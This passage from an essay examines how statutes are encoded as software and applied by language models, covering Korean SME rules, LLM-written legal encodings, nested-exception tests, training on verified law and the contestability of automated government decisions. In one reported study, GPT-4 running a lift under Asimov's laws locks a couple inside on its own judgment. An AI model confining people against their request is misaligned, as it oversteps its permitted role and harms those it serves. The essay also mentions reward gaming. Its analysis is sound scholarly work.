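| Size limits and three-year grace period | 87.8% | 83–86% | 73.5% |
| Also the 2014 transitional provision | 88.9% | 89–90% | 75.7% |
| Also the rule that a company gets the grace period only once | 89.1% | 89–90% | 76.8% |

The overall gain is only 1.3 percentage points, because the transitional provision protected a limited number of companies and expired in March 2018. While it was in force, the gain was 5.1 points. A team that looked only at the overall gain might conclude that the provision was not worth encoding, although it determined the status of many of the companies it was written for.

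The provision also contains the disputed sentence behind the 189 company-years on which two readings differ. It states that the protected companies "shall not be deemed SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises) under the article that grants the grace period. This could bar them from the grace period only while the protection lasts, or permanently. For a protected company that stays above the new limits, the two readings give these results:

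| Annual report for | Bar ends with the protection | Bar is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| 2018, 2019 and 2020 | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
| 2021 | Does not qualify | Does not qualify |

Either column could serve as a specification. A programmer could write a program for each, and a computer could check the proof that each program meets its specification, but the two programs would still give different results for 78 companies. Bae's own study shows how easily a reading can get into the checks. To test programs written by language models, Bae listed properties that a correct program should have. One was that the protected companies no longer qualify in the 2020 period, which is true only if the bar is permanent. A program that followed the other reading would have failed, even though no court or ministry has ruled out that reading.

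Of the companies' statements, 130 fit the permanent bar and 59 fit the other reading. Counted by company, 51 mostly fit the permanent bar, 26 mostly fit the other reading and one is tied. All six companies that gave an end date for their status fit the permanent bar. Nearly all the companies whose statements mostly fit the other reading had repeated, word for word, the sentence they used while the protection applied, so they may not have considered the question. Companies also had a reason to keep the status if they could, because it brings benefits.

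Legal arguments also support the permanent bar. The sentence lacks a phrase such as "while they are protected", and a temporary bar would extend the protection from a little over three years to more than six. A practising lawyer who reviewed the question agreed with Bae. The best argument for the temporary bar is that the sentence would still have a purpose, because it would stop the grace period from running at the same time as the protection. The permanent bar looks more likely to be right, but an agency that encoded it would still be making a legal decision.

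### Why matching practice is not enough

The statements are evidence of how companies applied the law, but they do not determine what it means. A company may misread the provision, copy last year's report or use the definition from a different statute. Korea's Ministry of Government Legislation holds that the statute gives a company in the grace period its status whether or not the company wants it. If a court ruled that the bar was temporary, the 130 statements that fit the permanent bar would be wrong, and a program that matched them would be wrong in the same cases.

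The same problem is worse when the records belong to the agency being checked. A program that reproduced every Robodebt calculation would have matched the department's practice completely.

Even the count of 130 to 59 depends on how Bae read the reports. An audit found that about 2% of the labels the software extracted were wrong, and before Bae corrected them the two readings were nearly tied. Bae then checked all 189 reports by hand. In 19 of them the company had written only "not applicable", which could not be classified with confidence. Without those reports, the count is 111 to 59. Small errors in the records matter most where few cases decide a question, which is usually where the law is in doubt.

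An encoder can also fit the program to practice, sometimes for good reasons. The law did not make entirely clear when the three-year grace period starts. Bae chose the earlier of two possible dates after seeing that it matched the companies' statements better, which raised agreement from 87.3% to 89.1%. Bae then repeated the choice on half the companies and tested it on the other half, where the earlier date also matched better. This rules out a chance result from particular companies, but not a mistake that most companies share. Once an encoder has used the records to choose a reading, the same records cannot confirm that it is correct.

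Disagreement with practice does not prove a legal error either. Bae examined 60 of the 1,183 remaining mismatches. About a third seemed to involve companies that fail a test the program left out, which requires independence from larger groups, and about a quarter involved a grace period that a company had used up before the data began. In most of these cases, the program lacked a fact rather than misreading the law. Such a comparison is useful because it produces a list of mismatches, which an agency can sort into missing data, mistakes in the records and open legal questions. The agency can then take the legal questions to someone entitled to answer them.

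The way a standard is applied in practice may change too quickly to serve as a target for a program. Bae's study also covers German hospitals, which must perform a minimum number of certain operations to be entitled to continue them. Insurers review each hospital's entitlement, and the outcome can depend on whether the insurers have "justified substantial doubts". Over the four years in the data, the share of hospital sites below the minimum that were still entitled rose from 34% to 64%, as the rules on applying that standard changed. A program fitted to the early decisions would have rejected many of the hospitals that insurers later accepted.

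## Language models that write the code or read the law themselves

An agency can use a language model to write the encoding, which the agency then checks and runs like any other program, or to read the statute and the claimant's file and decide the case directly. For the redrafted benefit clause, the first approach uses the model once, to produce a condition such as `weekly_income < 400`, which the program applies to every later claim. The second approach uses the model for each claim.

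When a model misreads the clause while writing code, a lawyer can find the mistake in the code before launch, and an uncaught mistake affects everyone in the same position. A model that misreads the clause while deciding claims may instead refuse one claimant and pay the next one with the same facts.

### Models that write the encoding

Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages a day by hand, with a serious risk of burnout. They tested whether language models could do the work, using the complaint-handling rules in an Australian telecommunications code. The models had to write defeasible rules and label each one as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. The researchers then compared the output with 52 rules written by experts.

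OpenAI's o3, given detailed instructions and three examples, wrote 57 rules, 36 of which fully matched an expert's rule in meaning. A version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on other parts of the code wrote 45 rules, and 36 of those also fully matched. Both models therefore reproduced 69% of the experts' rules.

Some of the mismatches were the experts' fault. One clause requires a supplier to explain its escalation process to a consumer who is unhappy with the timeframes or who asks for urgent treatment. The experts had encoded only the first trigger. Several models encoded both and lost marks for the extra rules.

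The models did worse with cross-references. Another clause lets a supplier close a complaint if the consumer consents or if the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a condition for having complied with clause 8.2.1(c), but did not connect it to their own encoding of that clause. In a finished program, a user would have to say whether the supplier had complied, much as users of the nationality program had to say whether William had a right of abode. The researchers tried giving the models a list of the names the models had already used, but the models began using those names where they did not belong.

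Graus compared the programs' outputs, which is a better test. He asked GPT-5.1 to write decision models for the Dutch environmental permit portal, giving it the legal text, one example and a list of the required inputs and outputs. For 58 of the portal's models, he could run the new version and the official one on every combination of inputs. The outputs matched in 51% of cases on average, or 53% when GPT-5.1 also received labels showing who does what to whom in the legal text.

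The results varied a lot around the average. Graus generated each model five times, with a different example each time. If only the best of the five is counted, a third of the programs matched the official model on every case and half matched on at least 90% of cases. This result is encouraging, but Graus could pick the best attempt only because he had an official model to compare it with. An agency encoding a new statute has no such model, so it would need a good set of cases that lawyers had already worked out.

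Looking at a program's structure would not help much either. One program about wind-turbine noise closely resembled the official version but gave the same result in only 30% of cases. Another, about alarm systems, had two decision steps where the official version had nine, but was right every time.

Stronger models have since replaced all of these and would probably make fewer mistakes, but they cannot remove disagreements that come from the law itself.

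### Searching for the cases where encodings disagree

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, found a way to bring such disagreements to a lawyer's attention. They worked with ten provisions of EU law, including articles of the GDPR and the AI Act:

1. Nine models each turned every provision into a tree of yes-or-no conditions, joined by operators such as "and" and "or".
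2. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the conditions that meant the same thing in different trees, because the nine models had used different names and levels of detail.
3. For each pair of trees, a solver searched for every combination of answers that produced different results.
4. Claude turned a selection of these combinations into short stories about imaginary people and companies, for a legal expert to judge.

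Given the two definitions of "vehicle" from the park example, the solver would report the combinations of features that fit the memorial truck and the delivery robot, without anyone having to think of either object first.

Of the 304 pairs of trees with enough in common to compare, about half gave the same result in every case. Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from its peers in 71% of its pairs and Qwen 3.5 in 32%. These figures measure how unusual a model's readings were, and Vernie and Grabmair warn against treating them as a ranking of quality. Pairs that shared more structure did not have noticeably fewer disagreements.

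The most interesting disagreement concerned Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans systems that sort individuals by race using biometric data such as their faces. The ban has an exception that mentions labelling or filtering "lawfully acquired" datasets and also categorising biometric data in law enforcement. It is unclear whether "lawfully acquired" applies to both. Simplified, the two readings are:

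```
exempt if lawfully_acquired and (labelling or law_enforcement)
exempt if (lawfully_acquired and labelling) or law_enforcement
```

In the story, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from faces. The encodings from Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 prohibit it, while those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 allow it. The European Commission and civil-society groups also disagree about this exception. An agency that had asked only one of these models would have received an encoding with the brackets in one place or the other, and probably no warning that their placement mattered.

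Another disagreement came from a mistake by Kimi K2.5. EU consumer law protects people from unfair contract terms that they did not individually negotiate, and a business that says a term was negotiated has to prove it. Kimi's encoding treated a term as not negotiated only if the business had drafted it in advance and could not prove that it was negotiated. In the story, a gym manager improvises a clause at the sign-up meeting that caps the gym's liability for injuries at €500. The customer cannot change it, and the gym has no evidence of any negotiation. Under Kimi's encoding, the clause is not unfair because nobody had drafted it in advance.

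Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 reached the right result. But GLM-5.1 and Kimi shared a different mistake. Both treated advance drafting as the definition of "not negotiated", when it is only one standard case in the directive. Comparing those two models could not reveal this error. The models also saw only the text of each article, without the official guidance or court decisions that a lawyer would have consulted. Even so, an agency could use this method now. Asking nine models for an encoding costs much less than hiring nine teams, and each story raises a specific question for the agency's lawyers to answer.

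### Models that apply the rules directly

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models that read a set of rules and decide cases themselves. They concentrated on exceptions to exceptions. In an invented law on spacecraft crews, applicants need 500 flying hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. As code, this takes one line:

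`passes if (hours >= 500 and licence) or (age >= 60 and not orbital) or hours >= 1000`

An applicant aged 59 with 1,000 hours and no licence passes, but in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant every time. The researchers then ran Opus 4.6 ten times on each of the seven spacecraft cases it had failed, and all 70 answers were wrong. Taking the majority answer from several runs would therefore not have helped.

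The other main test used an invented construction insurance policy with five levels of exception. The April insurance test added 16 cases. The table shows how many cases each model got wrong.

| Model | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Insurance, March | Insurance, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 68 | Not tested | 2 of 58 (3.4%) | 0 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 0 of 68 | Not tested | 0 of 74 |
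| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 68 (10.3%) | 1 of 68 (1.5%) | Not tested | 0 of 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 68 (8.8%) | 8 of 68 (11.8%) | Not tested | 2 of 74 (2.7%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 of 68 (25%) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5-nano | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Not tested | Not tested | 12 of 58 (20.7%) | 9 of 74 (12.2%) |

GPT-5.3 got 4 of 11 insurance cases wrong, and OpenAI withdrew the model before anyone could repeat the test. On 20 harder insurance cases, Opus 4.7 made two mistakes and Sonnet 4.6 made one. GPT-5.4 made one mistake on its default setting and none on a setting that led it to reason before answering.

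By April the best models had almost closed the gap, so it would be wrong to conclude that models cannot follow nested exceptions. The more lasting problem is that Opus 4.6 improved and Sonnet 4.6 got slightly worse under the same names, with the same prompt and no announcement. An agency that tested and approved Sonnet 4.6 in March would have been running a slightly different model by April.

Simpson and colleagues tried to fix Opus 4.6 with better instructions, which told it to consider each exemption separately and warned it about chains of exceptions. It then wrongly rejected four applicants instead of seven, but it also wrongly approved 20, including some who were one hour short of the minimum.

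Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, a company deploying a competing system in which a model writes the rules and a solver applies them. Their engine scored 100%, but this is weak evidence because the expected answers came from the same rules the engine was running. The lead author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance cases, and no insurance professional has checked them. A fairer test used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public set of legal questions. When Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts and the engine applied the rules, 94.8% of the answers were right, compared with 91.8% for Sonnet 4.6 alone and 92.6% for Opus 4.7 alone. The combined system used hints that the researchers had tuned on other cases, so its real advantage may be smaller.

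A model can also write out the logic and then reason through it without a solver. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found this more accurate than either asking for a direct answer or passing the logic to a solver. But the models sometimes misread the formulas or added unstated assumptions, while the solver drew only conclusions that strictly followed. A statute always leaves some things unsaid, so a model that fills them in will often be right where a solver cannot reach an answer. Nobody has approved these additions, though, and a reader may not notice them.

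### Whether models that understand fuzzy language still need code

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that government AI agents should refuse to break certain core laws even when ordered to. Earlier writers doubted that a machine could do this unless someone first turned the law into code. If a court ordered a robot to ignore race, for instance, someone would have to translate the order into instructions the robot could execute. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan reply that this worry applied to older AI, which ran on formal rules written by people. Today's models, they argue, learn the nuances of language from examples and, despite many flaws, can now understand fuzzy concepts. An agent can therefore read the law as written and consider whether an action would violate it.

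They are right about comprehension. A model can read the account of the claimant who sent two job applications while nursing a sick parent, pick out the fact that the parent was in hospital for three of the five working days, and relate this to the purpose of the clause. The code in the redrafted clause can only refer the question to an official.

But understanding "reasonable steps" does not settle whether two applications were enough. Two well-informed officials could disagree about that, and so could two models. Whoever writes the model's instructions can tip the answer either way:

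> Accept the job search unless the file shows that the claimant could easily have done more.

> Accept the job search only if the claimant shows that she did everything she reasonably could.

Both sentences are plausible explanations of the statutory phrase, but the first puts the burden of proof on the agency and the second puts it on the claimant, as `and not` did in the nationality program. By writing either sentence, the agency still encodes the law, but in English.

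O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list legal uncertainty as an open question. Their argument works best for flagrant crimes, such as an order to kill a political rival, where every plausible reading of the law gives the same answer. But they also want agents to obey the Fourth Amendment, whose ban on "unreasonable" searches has more than one plausible reading.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives a strange example of how a model can apply a broadly worded rule. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. In the scenario, GPT-4 learned of a deadly outbreak outside, and a couple asked to go to the lobby. It locked them in. When told that some time had passed, it let them out, on the ground that confinement was now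 doing more harm than good.

They also measured how often models disagree about the same written rule. Five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether chatbot replies complied with 56 rules that the researchers had adapted from principles Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. At least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the rules, and in more than 85% for two of them, including a rule that replies must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

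Part of this disagreement is probably less serious than it looks. The conversations were ordinary, and it is hard to say whether a bread recipe shows a desire to benefit humanity. The models may often have disagreed about whether the rule was relevant. A benefits agency would have the same difficulty with a rule that does not specify whom it covers.

The researchers then told the models to interpret the rules using methods borrowed from the courts. A narrow method keeps close to the words, while a broad one looks to the purpose. Naming a method usually reduced disagreement, though the effect varied by rule, and the choice of method changed some answers. Without instruction, the models generally leaned towards the broad reading. Under the benefit clause as first written, the woman who has stopped looking for work because she starts a job on Monday would be refused on a narrow reading and paid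 on a broad one.

Rewriting the rules worked even better, but it changed what some of them required. One rule said that a reply must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. The revised version says that a reply must not "promote or condone" them. The bread recipe now clearly complies, and disagreement over the rule nearly vanished. But the revision turned a duty to oppose something into a duty not to support it. A lawyer would notice that change immediately, though most of the seven people who reviewed the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning.

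### Who chooses the reading during training

A developer can also build an interpretation into the model during training, where it is much harder to find than in instructions, which are short enough to read. In constitutional AI, the training method that He and colleagues examine, a model criticises and corrects draft answers using a written principle, and the developer trains a new model on the corrected versions. In a second stage, a model judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and the developer uses these judgements as the reward for further training. If the judging model interprets "harm" to include damage to someone's reputation, the trained model will tend to interpret it that way too.

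*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares language models to judges. A judge works from precedent and a model from training data, and both need something more when those sources support several answers. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because judges normally publish their reasons and the losing side can appeal. He et al. point out that training has no equivalent to an appeal.

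In January 2026, *Claude's new constitution* replaced Anthropic's list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways. It kept firm rules for a few matters with especially high stakes. In the old choice between rules and standards, Anthropic mostly chose standards. A model that knows the reason for a rule should cope better with a case like Fuller's sleeping passenger, where a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose. It also has more room to decide what the purpose requires. The rules that He and colleagues rewrote take the opposite approach, using wording that leaves less to interpret.

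Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose to train models on verified law. A model would translate statutes into an extended version of Catala, and a small checking program, separate from the model, would test each translation. The model would then get a reward based on the results. The authors suggest some weights purely as an illustration:

| What the checker tests | Share of the reward |
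|---|---|
| Each operation applies to the right kind of object | 0.1 |
| The program has no gaps or conflicts | 0.2 |
| It passes a suite of test cases | 0.4 |
| It satisfies general properties, such as never producing a negative tax | 0.2 |
| Its rules and exceptions follow the structure of the statute | 0.1 |

The largest share of the reward goes to the test cases, which would come from legal commentaries and worked examples. If a leading commentary takes one side of a disputed question, the model gets a higher reward for agreeing with it. Bae's test for model-written Korean programs, which assumed that one reading of the transitional provision was correct, would have the same effect if used as a reward. Heydari and Leowald say that a model cannot game this kind of reward because the checker is exact, though they accept that a program can encode the wrong rule and pass. They are right about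 the mechanical checks, but an exact check of a disputed answer still trains the model to take a side.

They also account for open texture by promising less for open questions than for calculations. For calculations such as court deadlines, they promise proof that the result follows from the encoded rules. For open questions, they promise only that the argument covers every required step. In US constitutional law, for example, courts consider five factors when deciding whether an activity affects interstate commerce enough for Congress to regulate it. The checker could confirm that the model had addressed all five, but not whether growing marijuana at home is "economic". Even these structural checks contain legal opinions. One holds that if an activity is not economic, the other factors cannot make up for that, which is a claim about how much weight the economic factor carries.

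Heydari and Leowald expect the open part of the law to shrink as courts decide more cases. If a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it is fast and dangerous, a later court has to treat a fast motor scooter the same way. This does happen, but words that seemed settled can become doubtful, as "passenger" did in the case of the pregnant driver in Texas. Heydari and Leowald's proposal is still theoretical, and they have not yet tested it against other systems.

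### Which approach suits which provision

| | Model writes code | Model applies the law directly |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same facts give the same result until somebody edits the code | The result can change with the wording of the file or an update from the supplier |
| New cases | The program gives an ordinary answer unless somebody planned for a referral | The model can notice that a case is unusual, but may improvise |
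| Inspection | A lawyer can read each condition, and a solver can search for odd results | A reviewer can read the instructions and sample the decisions |
| Correction | A programmer changes a line and reruns the tests | Somebody rewrites an instruction, which may change the results of unrelated cases |

An agency can reduce some of the weaknesses of direct application. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no supplier can change the model without telling the agency. It can also ask the model to explain each decision, although the explanation may not reflect what produced the decision.

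Code is better than a model reading the law afresh for each claim when the rules are income limits, deadlines, conversion factors or chains of exceptions, especially if thousands of people have similar claims. There is little reason to pay for a model to interpret `weekly_income < 400` every time, and even a 1% error rate would mean 10,000 wrong decisions per million claims. One model can draft the code, or several can write competing drafts for a solver to compare. The agency's lawyers should then decide the disputed cases and approve one version.

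Direct reading is more useful for standards such as "reasonable steps" and "good character", where code can do little more than prompt the user for an answer. The model can summarise the evidence, find similar past decisions and suggest an answer, and an official can then decide. Direct reading also makes sense for provisions that an agency applies only a few times a year, since encoding and testing them would cost more than having someone review each case.

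Many provisions need both code and a language model. In the nationality rules, code can handle the conditions and exceptions that define "settled", but not the vague phrase "ordinarily resident". A model could read the file of the mother who works in Dubai and set out the evidence for and against her being ordinarily resident, leaving an official to enter the answer. The agency should manage the model's instructions as carefully as the code. A lawyer should approve them, and the agency should keep a record of earlier versions and rerun a fixed set of test cases whenever the instructions or the model change.

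## The encoder's power and how people can contest an encoding

Whoever approves an encoding, whether it is code or a page of instructions for a language model, chooses a reading of the law for people who have not applied yet. Nobody has disputed that reading, and most of the people it affects will never learn that anyone chose it.

### From the counter to the design office

Officials at the Dutch student grants department used to decide each application themselves. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were getting on. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers took over this work. By the early 1980s, the computer proposed a decision and an official accepted or rejected it, usually by pressing a button. After a detailed new statute in 1986, staff only typed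 in forms. A student had to object formally before the application reached a person who could assess it.

System designers, legal policy staff and IT experts now had the discretion that the officials had lost. They decided how to define vague terms, for example, and how to link one agency's records to another's. They also turned the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, but an administrative court rejected their interpretation.

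The encoder's power differs from an official's or a judge's in several ways:

| | Official | Judge | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they interpret the law | When a claim arrives | After both sides have argued | Before any claim exists |
| Whom the reading affects | One claimant at a time | The parties, and later cases if it sets a precedent | Everyone the program covers |
| Authority to interpret | A statute or delegation | The constitution or a statute | Often none |
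| What the claimant sees | A decision, sometimes with reasons | A judgment with reasons | Often only a result |

An encoder's interpretation can govern thousands of cases, as an appeal court's precedent can, but the encoder may hear no argument and publish no reasons, and usually has no legal mandate to interpret the law. Bovens and Zouridis regard this power as mainly a problem of political control, because designers are in effect drafting rules. They want parliament to be able to check and adjust the digital version of its legislation.

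### What code leaves people to argue about

Legalism here means the attitude that people should follow rules as written without thinking about them. In *Digisprudence*, Diver (2022) argues that software imposes an extreme form of this attitude, which the book calls computational legalism. Someone who reads a legal rule can doubt it, interpret it or even disobey it. A driver who was speeding to get an injured passenger to hospital can explain this to a police officer, but code takes effect without any such conversation. Diver also argues that code, in Hart's terms, has only a core and no penumbra. That core reflects the designer's understanding of a word, which may differ from the legislature's or the courts'.

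Diver writes mainly about commercial software, which often does not implement a statute. When a program applies an Act, however, a benefit claimant can argue that it misapplied the Act, and an encoder can have it refer doubtful cases to an official. Encoded law most resembles commercial software when neither option works in practice.

In government, a legislature normally enacts a rule, an agency applies it, and a court has the last word on what it means. Hildebrandt (2020) argues in *Code-Driven Law* that applying a rule automatically through code combines all three steps, so people have fewer chances to object before it affects them. Hildebrandt also warns that people may have to describe their lives in terms they do not recognise, and that an appeal may cover only what the system can process. The woman who has stopped looking for work because she starts a job on Monday would have this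 problem if the claim form only had space for the steps she took this week, because she could not enter the new job.

When a program gives a strange result, people tend to ask whether it has a bug. Grimmelmann (2023), in *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs*, shows that this is partly a social question. The essay distinguishes three meanings a program can have:

- Its **naive** meaning is whatever it does on a particular computer, including any hardware faults.
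- Its **literal** meaning is what it would do on a computer that works correctly.
- Its **ordinary** meaning is what reasonable programmers would expect it to do if it had no bugs.

Suppose a cash machine's software pays out $1,000 to anyone who holds down the right six buttons. The payout is part of the code's literal meaning but not its ordinary meaning. To call it a bug, we have to rely on what programmers and users expect from cash machines.

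Those expectations are a poor guide to how an encoding of law should behave, because programmers will expect the program to do what the agency ordered. Marieke Huisman, a computer scientist who replied to Grimmelmann's essay, would instead compare the program with its specification, but Robodebt's code would have passed that test. A claimant needs to be able to compare the program with the statute.

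### The case for letting encoders choose

The old Dutch system of student grants shows why somemight prefer the encoder. Officials gave one girl a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. A program would not have seen the car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems fully supported them.

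Encoding also exposes questions that officials can leave vague. Officials may each have their own idea of what "weekly income" means, and no claimant can challenge them all. A published encoding contains one reading, which anyone can examine. If a court rejects that reading, the agency can correct it for everyone by changing the program. When the Dutch court rejected the reading of the travel rules, it was ruling on an interpretation built into the system rather than on one official's habit.

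This argument is strong, and it partly answers Diver and Hildebrandt. They compare code with law at its best, where people can contest a rule before an independent court, but a student in the 1970s was more likely to meet the official who disapproved of cars. Encoding moves discretion to where the public could see and correct it.

The argument assumes, though, that the agency publishes its reading and changes it after losing. Consistency can also be unfair. Dutch prosecutors could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign was missing. The law no longer allowed this under the automated system introduced in 1990. Bovens and Zouridis consider it arbitrary to ignore relevant circumstances, even if the system ignores them for everybody.

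### Telling people which reading the agency used

Claimants cannot contest a reading unless they know that a program applied it. France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 requires agencies that base a decision on an algorithm to say so in the decision. The recipient can then ask for the algorithm's rules and the main features of how the agency applied them. Larger agencies must also publish the rules of their main algorithms online.

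These rights are valuable, but somebody has to use them and understand the answer. The researchers who reconstructed the French income tax program had most of the rules and still needed more than a year. Australia has made less progress on disclosure. LSJ reports that in mid-2026 the country's privacy regulator was still developing guidance on transparency in automated decisions.

Even a clear description of the software may not give a claimant anything to argue with. Hildebrandt distinguishes an explanation of how a program works from a legal justification of its decision, and thinks people should get both. Take the woman with the monthly salary, whom the program refused under the original benefit clause although she earns less than 400 a week. The agency could write:

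> Our system calculated your weekly income as 412.50, which is above the limit of 400.

Or it could write:

> Under the Act, we pay people whose "weekly income" is below 400. The Act does not define that term. We add up the payments you received in the last 28 days and divide by four. If your employer pays you monthly, this method may overstate your income.

Both letters are accurate, but only the second identifies the provision and the reading of it. She could answer that letter by sending a contract that shows her annual salary. Few agencies will include the letter's last sentence voluntarily, so a legislature that wants letters like this should require them.

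Citron, whose study covered the Colorado system, proposed that automated systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision. With this record, an agency could produce the second kind of letter with little extra work, if lawyers had written a short explanation of each rule. The audit trail would not reveal facts the program never collected. In Robodebt, it would have shown that the program had divided income correctly and calculated a debt.

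### A person with authority to depart from the output

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or if the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Government agencies are more likely to rely on a third exception, for decisions that a law authorises. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them, so a benefit claimant's protection depends heavily on how the legislature drafted the law.

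The word "solely" also leaves a gap. Hildebrandt asks whether a decision should count as automated if the responsible official does not understand it or has no power to change it. Formally, the Dutch officials of the early 1980s still decided every grant. Bovens and Zouridis cite research that found most errors occurred where expert systems gave only partial support, because officials relied on them too much. Having a person work with the program can therefore make decisions worse. Citron proposed requiring hearing officers to explain in detail why they had relied on a system's output.

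Australia recently did the opposite in home care for older people. A qualified assessor visits the person and enters clinical information into the Integrated Assessment Tool. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), the minister described the next step as an automated and "objective" application of the Aged Care Rules. Assessors lost the power to override the result on 1 November 2025, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The Aged Care Guide reports that nobody trialled the algorithm before its introduction.

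Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, collected more than 150 examples of wrong outcomes. The Senate supported a bill to restore the override, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. In October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that assessors still could not replace a result they thought clinically inappropriate, though the government expects to offer a review for exceptional circumstances from January 2027.

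One reasonable argument against a general override is that two assessors could give equally frail people different levels of care, which is the kind of inconsistency that encoding is meant to prevent. An agency could limit this by requiring a written reason for each override and counting the overrides. If assessors keep overriding the program for people with the same condition, the fault is probably in the encoding or in the rules behind it.

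Officials also need legal power to depart from the output. For a standard like "reasonable steps", they usually have it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises Australian agencies on preparing legislation, lists "whether a person has made reasonable efforts" among the decisions that involve judgement. It warns that an automated system may unlawfully restrict an official's discretion by applying fixed criteria to such decisions. But an official who paid someone over a fixed income limit would break the law, even in a sympathetic case. Bovens and Zouridis therefore recommend hardship clauses, which let officials depart from a rule when its result is plainly unjust.

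### Appeals, and whether there is a decision to appeal

An appeal usually starts from a decision, but a letter from an agency might not contain one, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows. In that case, a tax official generated a letter from a template without reading it, and the letter seemed to settle a taxpayer's whole debt, including interest. According to Accountants Daily, the system did not let the official edit the text or the interest calculation.

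All three appeal judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the tax office had agreed to accept the lump sum in full settlement. Two of them still ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to waive the interest needed both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expressed it. The letter was an outward act, but the official had not reached any conclusion about the interest. He mistakenly thought he lacked the authority to waive it.

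The majority accepted that this might seem unfair and that people might no longer be able to rely on official letters, but thought it was unlikely to happen often. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, doubted this because agencies were automating more of their work. He argued that the court should ask whether an official with authority had produced something that anyone would take as a decision. Otherwise, an agency could disown a letter by saying that its staff had meant something else. Pintarich's bank had also seen the letter before lending him the money. *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

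Kerr's view seems better suited to automated government. If a decision always needs a mental process, a program's refusal of a claim without human involvement is arguably not a decision, and the claimant may struggle to show that there is anything to review. The majority did not require a mental process in every case, since they said their test might not suit every issue. *Deliberation and automation* uses the case to argue for a flexible, modern meaning of "decision" in Australian judicial review law.

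A legislature can solve most of this problem with one sentence in a statute. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, automated decisions under Australian legislation need express statutory authority, and the statute must make a person, identified by title or position, ultimately responsible. The statute usually does this by treating the system's decision as that person's own. The claimant then has a decision to appeal, even if the official knew nothing about the case.

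Australia has authorised automated decisions one statute at a time. In 2024 the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of primary legislation that did so. Some included safeguards, while others gave only the authority.

A right of appeal can also be of little use. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) discusses automated decisions that the Administrative Review Tribunal cannot replace with its own. The tribunal can only order a new assessment, after which the system decides again. If the claimant objects to the encoded reading, reassessing the same facts will produce the same result. A tribunal needs the power to reject the reading and substitute a decision that does not depend on it.

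### Correcting everyone in the same position

A successful appeal normally changes only one person's result, and the program keeps applying the same reading of the law to everyone else. Robodebt continued this way despite tribunal rulings against it, until a test case and a class action dealt with the debts of people who had never appealed.

The law can make it harder to correct an error for everyone it affected. Under section 27 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998, when a test case shows that the department misread the law, other claimants can generally benefit only from the date of the ruling. This protects the government from large unexpected bills. But when software has applied the misreading to everyone, most of the people harmed may get nothing for the earlier period.

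A regulator that examines whole systems would not have to wait for individual appeals. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, along with a consistent legal framework for them. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations at least in principle, but promised only to consider these two. A public consultation on the framework ended in January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In mid-2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of developing the framework.

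Parliament still had not enacted one in September 2026, when the MP Kate Chaney introduced a private member's bill. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decisions, allow human override of high-risk ones and offer a fast review. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on its own version.

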